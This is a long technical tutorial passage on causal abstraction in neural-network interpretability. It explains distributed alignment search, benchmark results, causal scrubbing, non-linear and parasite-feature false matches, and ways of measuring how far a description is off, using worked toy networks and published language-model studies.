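We can check this on one of the cases that failed before, with (0, 1) as the base's first pair and (0, 0) as the source's. The base has H1 = 0 and H2 = 1, so v = −1/√2, and the source has u = 0. Converting back gives H1 = −0.5 and H2 = 0.5. The sum is 0, so the network proceeds as if the pair matched, as it should. (ReLU never outputs −0.5, so this swap has put the network into a state that no input produces.)

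We found this direction by reading the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for such directions by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that also trains networks. The user picks a layer and a number k of dimensions for the variable. Let h be the vector of activations in that layer, and let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a change of coordinates that preserves lengths and angles. One swap then works as follows:

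```
y_base = R·h_base        y_source = R·h_source
y_new  = first k coordinates from y_source, the rest from y_base
h_new  = Rᵀ·y_new
```

The network continues from h_new and produces an output. After the matching swap, the algorithm gives the answer that the network should have produced. IIA only counts agreements, so gradient descent cannot optimise it directly. DAS instead minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network assigns high probability to the algorithm's answer. Training adjusts only R and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The researcher then freezes R and measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

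When there are several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining block as holding activity that does not affect the behaviour in question. In our two-neuron example, that block is v.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each token at each layer. Searching these sites for a variable can take little compute. For binary variables, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trained a single direction at each candidate layer and token position, using five passes over the data in batches of 32, and kept the site that worked best.

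The user of DAS still has to guess k. For a layer with 1,024 dimensions, a complete search would mean running DAS 1,024 times. Wu and colleagues' extension, Boundless DAS, learns where each variable's block begins and ends. It gives coordinate i a mask between 0 and 1:

```
mask(i) = σ((i − start)/β) · σ((end − i)/β)
```

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each coordinate of y_new mixes the source, weighted by the mask, with the base, weighted by one minus the mask. Because the mask changes smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundaries, and the final evaluation rounds every mask value to 0 or 1. In Wu and colleagues' successful runs, a variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

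### Early results on small trained networks

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. The network took four random vectors as its objects and solved the task perfectly, even on vectors it had not seen. They tested whether it ran the circuit with B1 and B2. With sixteen neurons in the first layer, DAS found an alignment there with an IIA of 1.00, using eight dimensions for each variable. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, and the whole-neuron assignment closest to the learned alignment reached 0.73. Someone who tested only whole neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't run the circuit.

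The match existed only in the first layer. The best scores for the same hypothesis were 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, and chance is about 0.50. These scores are somewhat favourable to the method because each is the best of three runs and was measured on the pairs used to train the search.

The researchers also tested whether the directions for B1 contained something simpler. A network could, for instance, store both objects there and compare them later, and swapping both objects would then look the same as swapping the result "same" or "different". They trained a second rotation inside the B1 directions to look for the identity of the first object and did not find it, with an IIA of about 0.51.

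The second experiment turned out differently. BERT, a language model from 2018, had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. "Taxi" implies "car", for example, and a negation in the sentences reverses the direction. The proposed algorithm had one variable for the presence of negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, in the ninth of twelve layers. But here the second rotation split the implication variable into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The perfect score was compatible with a site that stored two words and no judgement about them. (Both descriptions predict the same output when we swap the whole site, and only a swap of half of it tells them apart.)

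### The price-range task

Wu and colleagues moved from these small cases to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The instruction gave a lower and an upper price and asked for "yes" only if an amount fell between them. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four algorithms that solve the task perfectly and ran Boundless DAS for each at seven layers and a range of token positions.

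| Algorithm | What its intermediate variables record | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | that, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two prices as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

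The first two algorithms do far better than a random rotation, and the last two do only a little better. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the boundaries separately. The left-boundary algorithm scores highest, by four points, but it also specifies the least about the computation, because it leaves the comparison with the upper price to the final step. Its higher score is therefore not evidence that Alpaca ignores the upper price.

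An IIA of 0.90 can exceed the model's accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes puts the model into a better state than its own processing did. The researchers also tested the two-boundary algorithm on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, and the highest IIA was still 0.71. Apparently the model often made the same two comparisons on these inputs and made its mistake elsewhere in the computation.

The alignments also transferred to new conditions. A left-boundary alignment trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. The two-boundary alignment scored 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and 0.83 when the required answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". The answer-format result is good evidence that the site represents the comparisons and not just a tendency towards the word "yes". Near the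 end of the network, the alignment no longer transferred between the two answer formats, as one would expect where the model prepares the specific word.

### A common benchmark

Each research group chose its own tasks and input pairs, so nobody could say which search method worked best. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) standardized the tasks, models and input pairs in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They also removed every example in which the model answered the base or the source incorrectly, so the scores, unlike those for Alpaca, describe only cases where the model succeeds.

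The input pairs have to distinguish between variables that normally go together. In multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its label. Muratore and Mathis give an example in which the base question has options labeled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question has options labeled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If we put the source's position into the base, the answer should become A, the fourth label in the base. If we put in the source's label instead, the answer should become D.

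Without such pairs, a trivial site would score very well. In the last layers, the vector at the final token mostly determines the next word, so replacing the whole vector transfers the source's answer. Whole-vector swaps reached 100% at their best layer for the label variable, but they reached only 68% for the position variable in Llama-3.1, a model with eight billion parameters.

The table gives the IIA at that model's best layer, as a percentage. In the city tasks, the prompt asks for one attribute of a city, and the swap should change the answer only if it targets that attribute.

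| Variable | Whole vector | DAS | Best later entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option | 68 | 91 | 94 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 83 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 64 | 79 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 70 | 79 |
| Carried one in addition | 45 | 65 | 65 |

The later entries come from the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team extended DAS with non-linear functions during training and gained up to 15 points on the city attributes. Maps this flexible can find variables the network doesn't have, so Arad and colleagues ask for further checks before anyone treats the gains as real.

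The benchmark's results are weak for the carried one in addition. For the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47, setting the carry to the source's value of 0 should change the output from 42 to 32. The best DAS score was 65% for Llama-3.1. For the smaller Gemma-2 it was 35%, which Mueller and colleagues consider chance level. The competition didn't improve on these scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or one that a rotation can't isolate.

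Results also vary between layers, which best-layer scores don't show. For the position variable in Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 77% across layers and reached 91% at the best one. A claim about the best layer is legitimate, since a variable need not exist in every layer, but it applies only to that layer.

Muratore and Mathis have since developed a method that, unlike DAS, doesn't need an executable algorithm. The user lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, and the method reads the expected answer from the model's own responses to the base and the source. On MIB it performed about as well as DAS with the same amount of data and training. Because the targets come from the model, the method can also be used where the model is wrong or nobody knows the right answer.

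Some benchmarks measure how much a swap shifts the model's preference between two answers instead of counting correct outputs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines one such benchmark, CausalGym, which covers 29 language tasks. The median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times the score for swapping a layer's whole state, depending on model size, even though a whole-state swap already transfers everything the layer holds about the source. DAS scores higher because it is trained to produce a large effect, so a high score on this measure doesn't mean the method has found the variable more precisely.

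### Switching parts off, and path patching

Interchange interventions are one of several tests that interpretability researchers run on the same hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three others. In a necessity test, the researcher disables a part of the network and checks whether the behaviour gets worse. In a sufficiency test, the researcher replaces everything except that part and checks whether the behaviour remains. In a specificity test, the researcher checks whether other behaviours stay the same.

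A part can pass the necessity test without carrying the variable in question. If we hold H1 at 0 in the equality network, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, because the network now gives the wrong answer for every input that begins with (1, 0). H1 is therefore necessary for the task, but the swap test shows that it can't stand for B1 by itself.

Path patching tests which route a piece of information takes. An ordinary swap changes a value for every later neuron that uses it, whereas path patching sends the source's value along selected connections and keeps the base's value on the others. To test the claim that the first pair influences the answer only through K1 and K2, we can use the base (1, 0, 0, 1), where both pairs differ and C = 1, and a source whose first pair matches. An ordinary swap of H1 and H2 changes the answer to C = 0. If only K1 and K2 receive the source's values, the second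 hidden layer becomes (0, 1, 1, 1), Y stays at 0 and the answer is still C = 1. The claim is therefore false, because the first pair also influences the answer through K3.

But if only K3 receives the source's values, the second layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), and again the answer doesn't change. A researcher who patched one route at a time would find no effect from either and might conclude that H1 and H2 are irrelevant here. Mueller and colleagues similarly warn that when methods score each connection separately, the scores may not predict what happens when several connections change together.

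### Causal scrubbing

In causal scrubbing, a test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the researcher makes only replacements that should change nothing according to the explanation, rather than changing a variable and predicting the new answer. As Erik and co-authors describe it, the test starts from a base input and the values that the algorithm's variables take on it. Each part of the network that stands for a variable then receives its value from a random input on which that variable is the same as on the base input. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant receive values from any random input. If the explanation is right, these replacements preserve the network's performance.

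When B1 is assigned to {H1, H2}, scrubbing may replace the setting (1, 0) with (0, 1), since B1 is 0 in both. The output doesn't change, so the explanation passes. When B1 is assigned to H1 alone, H2 counts as irrelevant and takes its value from an unrelated input. If we treat the second hidden layer as part of the output rule, the answer is then wrong in 5/16 of the samples.

Scrubbing compares averages, so the result depends on which quantity we average. The original network answers C = 1 on half of the inputs, and the scrubbed network does too, because its errors in the two directions cancel out. The wrong assignment would therefore pass if we compared average answers. But scrubbing raises the average error from 0 to 5/16, and researchers usually apply scrubbing to the loss, which measures error.

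The full method also splits the network into a tree, in which every route from input to output has its own copy of each neuron along the way. Two later neurons that normally receive the same value can then receive values from different inputs. Ordinary swaps can't produce these combinations, so the full method can expose errors that they miss. However, its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

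### Hypotheses on which the tests disagree

Erik and co-authors give an explanation that always passes causal scrubbing and fails the other tests. It has one variable for every neuron, and each variable stores the values of all its parents. For the equality network, it would pass the four inputs along to the end without comparing them. Scrubbing may replace a part only with its value on an input where the stored information is the same. Since the explanation stores everything, no replacement changes anything. The explanation would fail an interchange test because it outputs a list of inputs rather than the answer "same" or "different".

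A commenter on the comparison who had used scrubbing replied that the restriction to harmless replacements isn't fundamental, and that nobody had yet written up the extension. That may well be true, but the published version can't distinguish an explanation of the computation from a statement that all of it matters.

Their second example concerns early interchange tests, which swapped only one variable at a time. In a reconstruction of this example, the network has five copies of the same check, whether a number x lies between 5 and 10, and outputs the majority verdict. The proposed algorithm matches each copy to a variable, but two of the variables check only whether x is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and the fifth checks both. The algorithm outputs "yes" if at least four of the variables are true.

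Swapping one copy never changes the majority in the network, and swapping one variable never changes the algorithm's output, so the wrong algorithm has an IIA of 100% under single swaps. Swapping the first two copies together, with 7 as the base and 1 as the source, exposes the error. Three of the network's copies still output "yes", so its answer stays the same. In the algorithm, only three variables are still true, so its answer changes to "no". Causal scrubbing also exposes the error. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, the scrubbed network wrongly answers "no" on the base 7 in 5 of 16 equally likely cases.

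Tests that check each step separately disagree with both methods in other cases. If a network computes the same thing twice and averages the results, an explanation that includes only one copy can pass every local check, but swapping that copy alone has a smaller effect than the explanation predicts. The tests also disagree on a simulation of a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, if the network calculates with 64-bit numbers and the algorithm with 32-bit numbers. Each step matches almost exactly, but the tiny differences grow until the final positions are unrelated and IIA is close to zero.

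Whether the 32-bit algorithm is a good description depends on its use. It explains how the network simulates a pendulum, but it is useless for predicting where the pendulum will be after a long run. Erik makes a similar point about strictness in general. People who plan to edit activations have a strong reason to test how such edits affect the output, but it is far from obvious that any one of these tests is the right one for people who want to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

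## Checking that the search did not create the match

DAS and similar methods train an alignment map until swaps in the network give the algorithm's answers. Training can succeed because the network carries the algorithm's variables, or because the map supplies something the network lacks. The second can happen even in a circuit with seven variables.

### A relabelling that does the work

In the answer-first circuit described earlier, D1 is the verdict on the first pair, but C copies D2, which computes the final answer without using D1. Geiger and colleagues show that the earlier translation of its states into B1 and B2 is an invertible relabelling that turns it into the step-by-step circuit:

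| D1, D2 | B1, B2 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each pair of values appears once on the right, so we can also convert back. D1 is B1, and D2 is 1 if B1 equals B2.

We now swap B1, with (1, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0, 1) as the source. The base has D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, so B1 = 0 and B2 = 0. The source has B1 = 1. After the swap, B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, which convert back to D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, so C = 0. The step-by-step circuit also gives C = 0, because it compares 1 with 0. The two agree on every other swap too, so IIA is 100%.

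They agree because the relabelling performs the last step of the step-by-step algorithm. Each time we convert back, it sets D2 to 1 exactly when B1 equals B2. The answer-first circuit has no such step after D1.

We can also describe the intervention in the circuit's own variables. Forcing B1 to 0 means holding D1 at 0 and replacing the rule for D2 with "1 if A3 differs from A4". Forcing B1 to 1 means holding D1 at 1 and using the rule "1 if A3 equals A4". The intervention therefore changes the rule for the answer, although it appears only to set one variable. Geiger and colleagues still count the circuit as implementing the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the intervention reliably controls the output. But they doubt that the algorithm is a good explanation, because a description so different from how a system works is unlikely to predict what the system does with new inputs.

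A linear alignment map can't do this, because a swap then changes the activations by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base. If we write states as (D1, D2), that difference is (1, 0) both for base (0, 0) with source (1, 0) and for base (0, 1) with source (1, 1). A linear swap must therefore change D2 by the same amount in both cases. But the algorithm requires D2 to rise from 0 to 1 in the first case and to fall from 1 to 0 in the second.

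### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

The trick works in general. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), if an alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task exactly matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images.
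2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The match covers every intervention that uses values from runs on actual inputs, including runs with earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second assumption holds with probability one for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random. The third assumption can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

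The lookup network from the first section shows how such a map works. No group of its sixteen detectors can stand for B1, but suppose we number the inputs and describe the hidden layer with three new coordinates, one each for B1, B2, and the input's number. These have 4 × 16 = 64 combinations. Sixteen occur in ordinary runs, and the other 48 can arise only through swaps.

We can choose which activations each of those 48 combinations converts back into, as long as no two combinations share the same activations. If the algorithm's answer for a combination is C = 0, we choose activations in which a detector that feeds the output is at a level such as 0.5, and if the answer is C = 1, we use a detector that doesn't feed the output instead. We keep the map invertible by using a different level between 0 and 1 for each combination. Every swap then gives the algorithm's answer, because we built all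 the answers into the map.

The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. Sutter and colleagues choose the map so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state of the layer. This is possible because there are only countably many states to encode and uncountably many real numbers to encode them with. Each coordinate then contains enough information to compute any variable we assign to it. After a swap, the coordinates together determine the algorithm's output. By the third assumption, uncountably many activation states make the network produce that output, so an unused one is always available.

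The theorem does not apply to the thirteen-neuron equality network because the network violates the second assumption. Its first hidden layer is the same whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). Suppose an algorithm stores A1 at this layer and compares it with A2 later. Swapping in A1 = 1 should then give C = 1 for the base (1, 1, 0, 0) and C = 0 for the base (0, 0, 0, 0). But these bases produce identical hidden layers, so no map can make the network give different answers for them. A network rules out some false descriptions if and only if it discards information.

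### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, because constructing the map requires complete knowledge of the network's states. To test what a search can learn in practice, they replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as turn it.

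On hierarchical equality, IIA with rotations was again much lower in the third layer than in the first. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The earlier conclusion that the two judgements exist only in the first layer therefore depends on allowing only rotations. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

The search found no good match for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the hidden layers do encode this object, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their map.

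They also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%.

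After full training, the models with 31 and 70 million parameters still couldn't do the task. The search aligned them with the algorithm anyway, though less accurately than it had aligned their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' activations may become concentrated in a few directions, making the necessary information harder to reach.

A model that fails the task cannot match the high-level description exactly, because when the source and base inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its own wrong answer. But randomly drawn pairs rarely include this case, so a model can reach an IIA of 100% on them and still fail the task. Readers therefore need to see the model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA.

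The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while simpler non-linear maps reached perfect scores only later. The scores for rotations roughly followed the model's performance. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model.

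Their main caveat is that the learned maps did not generalise to new names. The maps worked on test sentences the search had not seen, so they had not simply memorised the training pairs. But IIA was low when the test sentences used a different set of names. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read their order.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow all maps, they can't learn anything from a high score. Networks do sometimes store variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's magnitude. They knew of no such case in a pretrained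 large language model. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. Where there is no good reason to assume linearity, they recommend weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they have no principled rule for doing so.

### Dormant pathways

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x:

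```
H1 = x        H2 = 0        H3 = x
output = 0·H1 + 2·H2 + 1·H3
```

Only H3 carries the effect of x to the output. H1 varies with x but does not affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. H2 could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Swapping along the direction halfway between H1 and H2, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, raises H1 and H2 by 2 each and gives the state (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value. The same calculation works for any two inputs, so this direction passes the test perfectly. The information about the input comes from H1, but the swap changes the output through H2, which contributes nothing to the output in ordinary runs.

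Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report finding it in GPT-2. DAS found a direction in one of the model's MLP layers (the feed-forward parts of a transformer) that seemed to encode the order of the names in the Juana and Kristi task, though earlier work had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect with facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. A swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights, which may explain why others could edit facts in layers that didn't store them. They don't reject DAS altogether. In the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between a transformer's layers, they found a direction for name order that also passed more detailed tests.

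Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a correct site will usually include some of that variation. In the equality network, for example, H1 and H2 together are a correct site for B1, even though swapping them also transfers the difference between them, which later layers ignore.

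In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticize the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that later layers ignore and repeats the swap along what is left. If the effect becomes much smaller, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to H3 in the copying network, which both sides consider the correct direction. The part that remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects H3.

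This result depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is less than 1 and so weakens the swap. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector to length 1, and they expect this to make the loss even larger. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, so the output becomes 5 and H3 passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because rescaling turns both remainders into the same vector. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and H3 keeps only 20%. Neither version of the test can identify the dormant pathway in this network, which supports the reply's conclusion but not its calculation.

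Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. In the MLP layers, IIA was between 0.0% and 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far a swap shifted the model's preference between the two names, and that preference can shift substantially without changing the answer.

The remaining disagreement is about what the description is for. The dormant pathway does exist in the network, and someone who wants to control the output can use it. But the network doesn't normally compute its answer this way. We can show this by holding H2 at 0 during the swap, which leaves the output at 1.

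Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat both kinds of case as part of a wider problem, which is that interventions can activate directions that are inactive in ordinary runs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, which later layers ignore, from pernicious divergence, which produces unnatural states that affect the computation. The earlier swap that set H1 to −0.5 in the equality network was harmless because later layers use only the sum of H1 and H2. Setting H2 to 2 in the copying network is pernicious because it opens a route that no input opens.

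### Parasite features

A false match can use a dormant pathway, but it can also use a direction that is active in ordinary runs and connect it to information normally unrelated to that direction. *Parasite Features* names this second kind of match.

We can build one in the equality network. Suppose that in all our test inputs, the second pair differs when the first pair is (1, 0) and matches when the first pair is (0, 1). Someone proposes that the network answers C = 1 if X1 is greater than X2, and C = 0 otherwise. This gives the right answer on all the test inputs. The difference H1 − H2 shows which input is greater, but later layers ignore it. They do use H3 + H4. The following coordinates connect the two:

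```
y1 = H1 − H2                  y2 = H1 + H2
y3 = H3 − (H1 − H2)/2         y4 = H4
```

We assign the proposed variable to y1. Let the base be (0, 1, 0, 0), where C = 0, and the source (1, 0, 1, 0), where C = 1. The swap changes y1 from −1 to 1 and leaves y3 at 0.5. When we convert back, H1 is 1, H2 is 0 and H3 rises from 0 to 1. The network now treats both pairs as different and outputs C = 1, as the proposed algorithm predicts. The other swaps between these test inputs also match the algorithm's predictions, so IIA is 100%. But the network never uses the order of X1 and X2. H3 changes only because our coordinates make it depend on y1.

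Sutter and colleagues call a direction discriminative if it separates the inputs into two classes, and steering if moving along it changes the output. In a parasite feature, a discriminative direction controls movement along a steering direction, even though the two are causally unrelated in the network. They admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define for a neural network. They accept as sufficient evidence either that the two directions concern unrelated features of the data or that they don't interact in the model's computation.

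They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a match whenever the classes are far enough apart. The proof uses these quantities:

- δ_disc: along the discriminative direction, one class lies above δ_disc and the other below −δ_disc.
- δ_steer: along the steering direction, states above δ_steer give one output and states below −δ_steer give the other.
- spread: the largest difference between two states of the same class along the discriminative direction.
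- max: the farthest that any ordinary state lies from zero along the steering direction.
- gap: the smallest distance from an ordinary state to a steering threshold.

Suppose the two directions are perpendicular. A swap then moves the base along the steering direction by λ times the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, and the map can use any λ. If source and base belong to different classes, that difference is more than 2·δ_disc, and the move must be large enough to cross the threshold from anywhere, so λ·2·δ_disc has to be at least max + δ_steer. If they belong to the same class, the move must not cross a threshold, so λ·spread has to be less than gap. Some λ satisfies both requirements if

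```
gap / spread  >  (max + δ_steer) / (2·δ_disc)
```

Tight, well-separated classes therefore make a false match easy. (A swap within a class only preserves the network's output, so it gives the algorithm's answer only if the network already did.)

A rotation is more limited because it can't stretch the difference and has to read and write along the same direction. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires δ_disc to be greater than max + δ_steer, as well as little variation within each class.

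The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. The first test was a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". In Pythia-1B, the search found a way for the subject's gender to control the verb using this map, and the effect was stronger than with a rotation. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5B, where the best scores were 2.83 for the new map and 2.03 for a rotation, on a logarithmic scale of how far the swap shifts the odds. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did just as well, with 2.53 against 2.46, so restricting the search to rotations didn't prevent the false match there.

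The carried one in addition is a more serious case because researchers had proposed it as a real variable. Rotations had done poorly on it in the MIB benchmark. With the slightly more flexible map, nearly all swaps at layer 20 of Llama-3.1 had the predicted effect. For example, swaps that removed a carry lowered the sum by 10. Someone who saw only this improvement might conclude that the model has a carry variable and that rotations had been too weak to find it.

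Three further results suggest otherwise. First, the researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Every version reached at least 96.6%. No sensible algorithm for addition changes the sum by 7 when there is a carry, so the success with 10 is weak evidence too.

Second, they plotted the two coordinates found by the search. They moved the states of test prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed. For the carry, the two classes of prompts were separated along one diagonal, while the outputs changed along the other. The original prompts were all in a region where the answer didn't change. For comparison, they made the same plot for ordinary subject-verb agreement, where singular and plural prompts were each in the region that produces their own verb form, so the direction that separated the inputs also controlled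 the output.

Third, they erased the two-dimensional subspace and let the model continue. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, or about three more errors per thousand problems. Erasing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The loss is slightly larger than in the random control but still small, so the model's addition hardly depends on this subspace.

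These results are evidence against the variable the search found, but they don't show that Llama-3.1 has no carry variable. Sutter and colleagues note that the model could still represent one non-linearly.

### What each check can miss

An untrained-network control repeats the entire search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is nearly as high as before, most of the match comes from the search. The random rotations in the price-range task are a weaker control, because nobody trained them to produce the right answers. Even a low score on the untrained copy doesn't rule out a parasite feature, which may depend on steering directions that form only during training. Running the search on the trained network with a deliberately false algorithm also helps, as in the test that changed sums by 7. A good score for the proposed algorithm means little if the false one fits too,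 and even if it doesn't, some other false algorithm might.

Restricting which maps the search can use makes a false match harder to create. Reporting scores for whole neurons, rotations and more flexible maps shows how much the result depends on the map's flexibility. However, a restricted search can miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, and the GPT-2 Medium result shows that even a rotation can produce a false match.

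Held-out inputs need to be of a new type, because new pairs of the same type may not reveal a false match. New names exposed the flexible maps in the Pythia experiment, but new words don't always help. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1, Sutter and colleagues trained a map so that a sentence's topic (entertainment or food) controlled whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. The training sentences used words such as "film" and "dinner", and the test sentences used new ones such as "concert" and "breakfast". The false match survived, and swaps between topics raised the probability of the target label relative to the other label about 37-fold. The most useful new inputs separate things that always occurred together in the original test. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) is enough to expose the false description of the equality network, because the description predicts C = 1 but the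 network outputs C = 0 without any swap.

Ablation tests whether the network needs the part that the search found. In the equality network, setting both H1 and H2 to half their sum removes the order of the first pair, and every answer stays correct. The evaluator should also erase random parts of the same size for comparison, since any erasure might do some damage. Unchanged accuracy is strong evidence against the proposed variable but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A large drop in accuracy doesn't confirm the variable either, as we saw earlier when holding H1 at 0. Ablation can't be used when the model doesn't perform the task, as with gender and verb number.

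A plot of the intervention landscape can show whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output. It works best for a variable with two values and a map with two coordinates, because a plane can't show all of a larger subspace. A right angle between the two directions suggests a parasite feature. The match can also be false when the angle is oblique, but then the plot alone may not be enough to tell.

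## Measuring how far the description is off

A single disagreement with the network rules out an exact match, whether the description fails once in a million cases or in half of them. Few descriptions of trained networks are exact, so researchers also need to measure how far off a description is. The result depends heavily on the measure they use. For example, the same description of the same network can have an error of 5/16 under one measure and 1 under another.

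### A general formula

Anyone who measures the error has to make four choices: which variables to compare (only the output, or internal ones too), a distance that turns each comparison into a number, an intervention distribution, and a summary such as the mean, a quantile or the maximum. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues combine them in one formula:

```
error = S[ D( τ(Run(L under i)), Run(H under ω(i)) ) ]    with i drawn from P
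```

P is the intervention distribution, D is the distance, and S is the summary. D compares the two sides of the equation for an exact transformation, so it is 0 for every intervention when the match is exact. D can leave some variables out of the comparison.

To get IIA from this formula, we draw interchange interventions from P, let D be 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and take the mean. This makes D a similarity, so the mean error is 1 − IIA. Readers have to check whether a higher score means a closer match. Geiger and colleagues call D a distance, but they accept a description when its score is above a cutoff, which only makes sense for a similarity.

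When we assigned B1 to H1 alone, IIA was 11/16, so the mean error is 5/16. The mean error rises if we also compare the internal variable B1. Suppose we read B1 from the network as 1 when H1 is 0, and count a swap as wrong if either B1 or C disagrees. When the source's first pair is (0, 1), the circuit has B1 = 0 but we read B1 = 1 from the network. The one swap in that row where the outputs agreed now counts as wrong too, so the mean error becomes 6/16.

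### Rounding before adding

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the formula with addition. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model can only add multiples of ten, and the state map rounds every number down to a multiple of ten.

For 17 + 25, the low-level model gives 42, which translates into 40. The high-level model adds 10 and 20 and gives 30, so the error is 10. For 12 + 25, the low-level model gives 37, which translates into 30. The high-level model also gives 30, so the error is 0. The high-level model is 10 too low exactly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits. If all pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

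No sum is off by exactly the mean of 4.5, and the mean changes with the intervention distribution. If all the numbers are prices that end in 9, every sum is off by 10. If all the last digits are between 0 and 4, every sum is correct. The result also depends on how distance is measured. The description is exactly right only 55% of the time, but its error as a percentage of the total is negligible for sums in the millions.

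### Worst-case error

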